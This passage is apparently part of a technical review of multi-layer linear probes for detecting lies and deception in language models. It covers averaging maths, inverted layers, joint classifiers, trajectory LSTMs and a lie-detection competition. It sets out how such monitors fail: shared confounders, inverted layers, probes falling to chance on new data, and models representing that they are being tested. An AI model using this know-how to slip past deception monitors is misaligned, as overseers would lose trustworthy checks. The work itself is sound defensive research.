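| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 0.883 |

The plain average beat the single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.005 to 0.05. Learning the weights added almost nothing. Fisher's method sets them by estimating how each pair of layers varies together, which takes 528 numbers for a 32-layer model. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the result was worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.09.

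The single-layer baseline may have been a little weak. Layers were compared on the same data used to train the probes, which can favour an overfitted layer. Each layer's score also came from a single attention head, one of several parallel parts of the layer's attention step. Using the full residual stream instead raised the averaged score on HELM by about 0.02 in five models, so it might have helped the single-layer probe too. The training and test statements always came from the same dataset, so these results don't show whether averaging helps with unfamiliar kinds of statement.

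### When averaging reduces errors

A probe gives some true statements much lower scores than others, and these may rank below false ones. As with errors in accuracy, part of this variation is shared between layers and part is specific to one. Suppose that, among statements with the same truth value, each layer's scores have variance σ² and any two layers' scores have correlation ρ. The average of m layers then has

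variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The layer-specific part of the variance, (1 − ρ)/m, shrinks as m grows, but the shared part, ρ, does not. If all the layers are equally good, averaging doesn't change the gap between the typical true and false scores, so a smaller variance means the two sets of scores overlap less. The table shows the AUROC of the average when each layer alone has an AUROC of 0.85 and the scores are normally distributed.

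| Layers averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The variances Guo and colleagues estimated imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Their actual gains were smaller than those in the table, probably because the single layer was one of the better ones and the average included weaker layers.

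Combining layers that are far apart should help more than combining neighbours, since their scores are usually less correlated. In nine combinations of model and dataset, Guo and colleagues found that AUROC rose as they increased the number of evenly spaced layers from two to eight. Using every layer did at least as well as using eight, and always beat using only the first or second half of the network.

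Some reported gains are too large for this explanation. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. Combining layers raised the AUROC over single-layer probes by 29% on an insider-trading test and by 78% on a harm-pressure test, in which models may answer wrongly to avoid helping with something harmful.

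An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a relative gain of 78% is possible only if the single-layer probe scored 0.56 or less, close to chance. Averaging equally good layers could not produce such a gain in any real model, because it would take more than 250 layers even if their errors were independent. Some other layers must have been much more informative than the baseline layer, or the method must have combined the layers in some way other than averaging.

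According to Guo and colleagues, Nordby and colleagues' method learns how to combine probes from selected layers. Learned weights can reverse the sign of an inverted layer, which a plain average cannot do. The ensemble's gain over a single layer would be partly an artefact if that layer suited a different kind of deception, or if test examples influenced the choice of layers for the ensemble. A fair comparison would use the same validation data to choose both the single layer and the ensemble.

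Nordby and colleagues also found that deception directions rotate gradually with depth, and they think this is why combining layers works. But rotation alone doesn't guarantee independent errors, because probes with different directions can still make the same mistakes.

### Shared confounders and inverted layers

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the layers share, and it can make the error more consistent. Suppose probes at six layers all respond to whether an answer follows the requested format, so that each has an AUROC of 0.15 on a test where false answers have the right format. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an AUROC of about 0.09, because averaging removes some of the noise that hid the confounder.

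If only some of the layers are inverted, their scores offset the others' when averaged. In the invented example from the previous section, the true statement "Boston is not in Australia" scored −1.8 at layer 8 and +1.8 at layer 16. The average is 0, so the statement can't be classified as true or false. With six equally strong layers, two of them inverted, the gap between true and false scores shrinks to a third of what it would be with none inverted. At a correlation of 0.5 between layers, the AUROC of the average would be about 0.67, compared with 0.85 for each correct layer alone.

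Leaving out the early layers reduces this risk but may not eliminate it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect false statements by models and read the same six relative depths in every model (0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9). These would be layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29 in Llama-3.1-8B, which they did not study. Layer 10 is the last one where Poulis and colleagues' probes were inverted on negated statements. The later layers would probably outweigh it, but the average would be better without it.

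Their averaging procedure has five steps:

1. Divide each layer's activations by their typical length, measured on 512 training examples.
2. Train a separate logistic regression probe at each of the six layers.
3. Drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69, so this removes only probes that have learned almost nothing.
4. After the reply to be judged, add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" Run the model once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and take the difference between each probe's two probabilities.
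5. Average the differences over the remaining layers.

All six layers passed the third step, and the highest loss among them was 0.51. The rule uses only training data, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could not have dropped a layer because it did badly on a test.

Preset depths can still miss the most useful layers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* examines where 11 models represent that they are being tested. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best layer for reading this was late in small models and early in large ones. If lie detection followed the same pattern, depths that suited a small model could be too late for a large one.

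### One classifier over several layers

A joint classifier receives the activations from several layers as one long vector. In the linear case, the score is

S(x) = w₁ · h₁(x) + w₂ · h₂(x) + … + wₘ · hₘ(x) + b

This is still a sum of one score per layer, but training sets all the weights together, so the classifier can use one layer to correct another. In the Boston example, the polarity-sensitive part of the score is four times as large at layer 8 as at layer 16. If the classifier computes

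4 × (score at layer 16) − (score at layer 8)

the polarity-sensitive parts cancel. Both true statements then score +9 and both false ones −9, although a plain average of the layers gives each negated statement a score of 0.

A classifier can learn this correction only if its training data include negated statements. On affirmative statements alone, the two layers give identical scores, so nothing in the data favours subtracting one from the other. Joint training therefore still requires varied data.

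Combining layers in one classifier makes overfitting easier. A linear classifier over all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 131,000 weights, compared with 4,096 for a single layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues built two larger joint classifiers on their six preset depths. One joins the layers at each token, compresses the result to 64 numbers and measures how those numbers vary together across tokens. The other is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and then between layers. For a model with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, these classifiers have about 3.2 and 7.3 million parameters, while the six separate linear probes have fewer than 25,000 in total. The joint classifiers also read many tokens while each separate probe reads one, so comparing them would not isolate the benefit of joining layers.

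In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) treat the whole grid of activations across layers and tokens like an image. Their classifier detects factual errors in generated text, but these errors are not necessarily lies.

### How activations move between layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, train a classifier on what each layer adds to the residual stream, rather than on the activations themselves. For token t and layer l, this displacement is

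d(t, l) = h(t, l + 1) − h(t, l)

They arrange the displacements in order, starting with the first token's through all the layers, then the second token's, and so on. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, uses them to estimate the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Subtracting neighbouring layers is meant to remove much of the information about wording that stays in the stream throughout. The removal is incomplete because a token's displacements add up to its final activation minus its initial one.

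Simpler measures, such as the size of each displacement or how sharply the path turns, did not work consistently across models and datasets.

Damirchi and colleagues trained classifiers on each of eight question-answering datasets and tested them on the other seven. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the datasets not used for training averaged 70.4% for the LSTM and 64.6% for a linear probe at the middle layer.

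A poor choice of baseline layer explains little of the LSTM's lead. For three of the training datasets, the paper also tested linear probes at each of the last 16 layers. Picking the best layer by test accuracy would have raised the linear probe's average by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while the LSTM led by 5.3 to 11.3 points.

The LSTM also reads every token and can learn non-linear patterns, so its lead may not come from using more layers. Versions with restricted input help separate these effects. The table gives their average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

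| Classifier and input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, all layers, all tokens | 79.3% | 76.3% |

At a single layer, the LSTM did no better than the linear probe. Adding layers helped in both cases and accounted for nearly all the improvement on ARC-Easy.

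The ARC-Challenge result depends heavily on one odd figure. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, although one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the full LSTM's lead over the linear probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

The evidence for using displacements is weaker than the evidence for using many layers. An LSTM given ordinary activations transferred better than one given displacements when both were trained on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), but worse when both were trained on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). The two transferred about equally well when trained on ARC-Easy. All these tests used correct and incorrect answers in text that the language model read, so they don't show whether the method detects lies.

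### Probes in a lie-detection competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an AI research group that led for most of the month, trained more than ten linear probes. Many did well on the development data but fell to chance or became inverted on new data. After the competition, the group tested five of the probes on a wider collection of deception datasets, and all five were significantly inverted on at least one.

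EleutherAI suggests that the probes detect real signals whose relationship to lying changes with the situation. It does not discuss the choice of layer in its account of the competition, so it is unclear whether using other layers or averaging across layers would have prevented any of the inversions.

The group's final entry relied mainly on both a second model's judgment of the conversation text and the suspect model's own assessment of its reply. It used one linear probe, and only when the conversation involved tools and the second model found no factual claims to check. Its average AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.926 for the group's entry that did not use the suspect model's internals.

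In hindsight, EleutherAI would use several narrow probes, each for a different property, such as whether a reply is terse or factually inaccurate. These probes may make less correlated errors than probes trained on the same examples at different layers, which would make them more useful to combine.

### The choices that remain

Anyone who combines layers has to decide how to scale their scores. If one layer's scores run from −10 to +10 and another's from −1 to +1, the first will dominate a plain average. Guo and colleagues tried giving every layer's scores the same spread before averaging. This raised the AUROC by at most 0.002 and in one case lowered it by 0.011, probably because a more accurate probe tends to give more extreme scores, and equalizing the spread removes the extra weight it should get.

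Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores limits the influence of any one layer, which can change a verdict. If four layers score a statement +8, −2, −2 and −2, the average score is +0.5, which means "true". The sigmoid function converts those scores to probabilities of about 1.00, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.34, meaning "false". The two methods had nearly the same AUROC in Guo and colleagues' tests, but it still isn't safe to choose between them after seeing a disputed statement.

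The choice of layers offers even more freedom, since there are 906,192 ways to pick six layers from 32. Many of these sets overlap and would score almost the same, but picking the set with the best test score reintroduces selection optimism.

Choosing the set of layers in advance therefore matters more than making it large. In the earlier table, with a correlation of 0.5, going from six layers to 32 raises the AUROC by only about 0.01, which is no more than the typical overstatement from choosing a single layer on test data. Researchers can compare several sets inside nested cross-validation, as long as they also choose the scaling and weights there.
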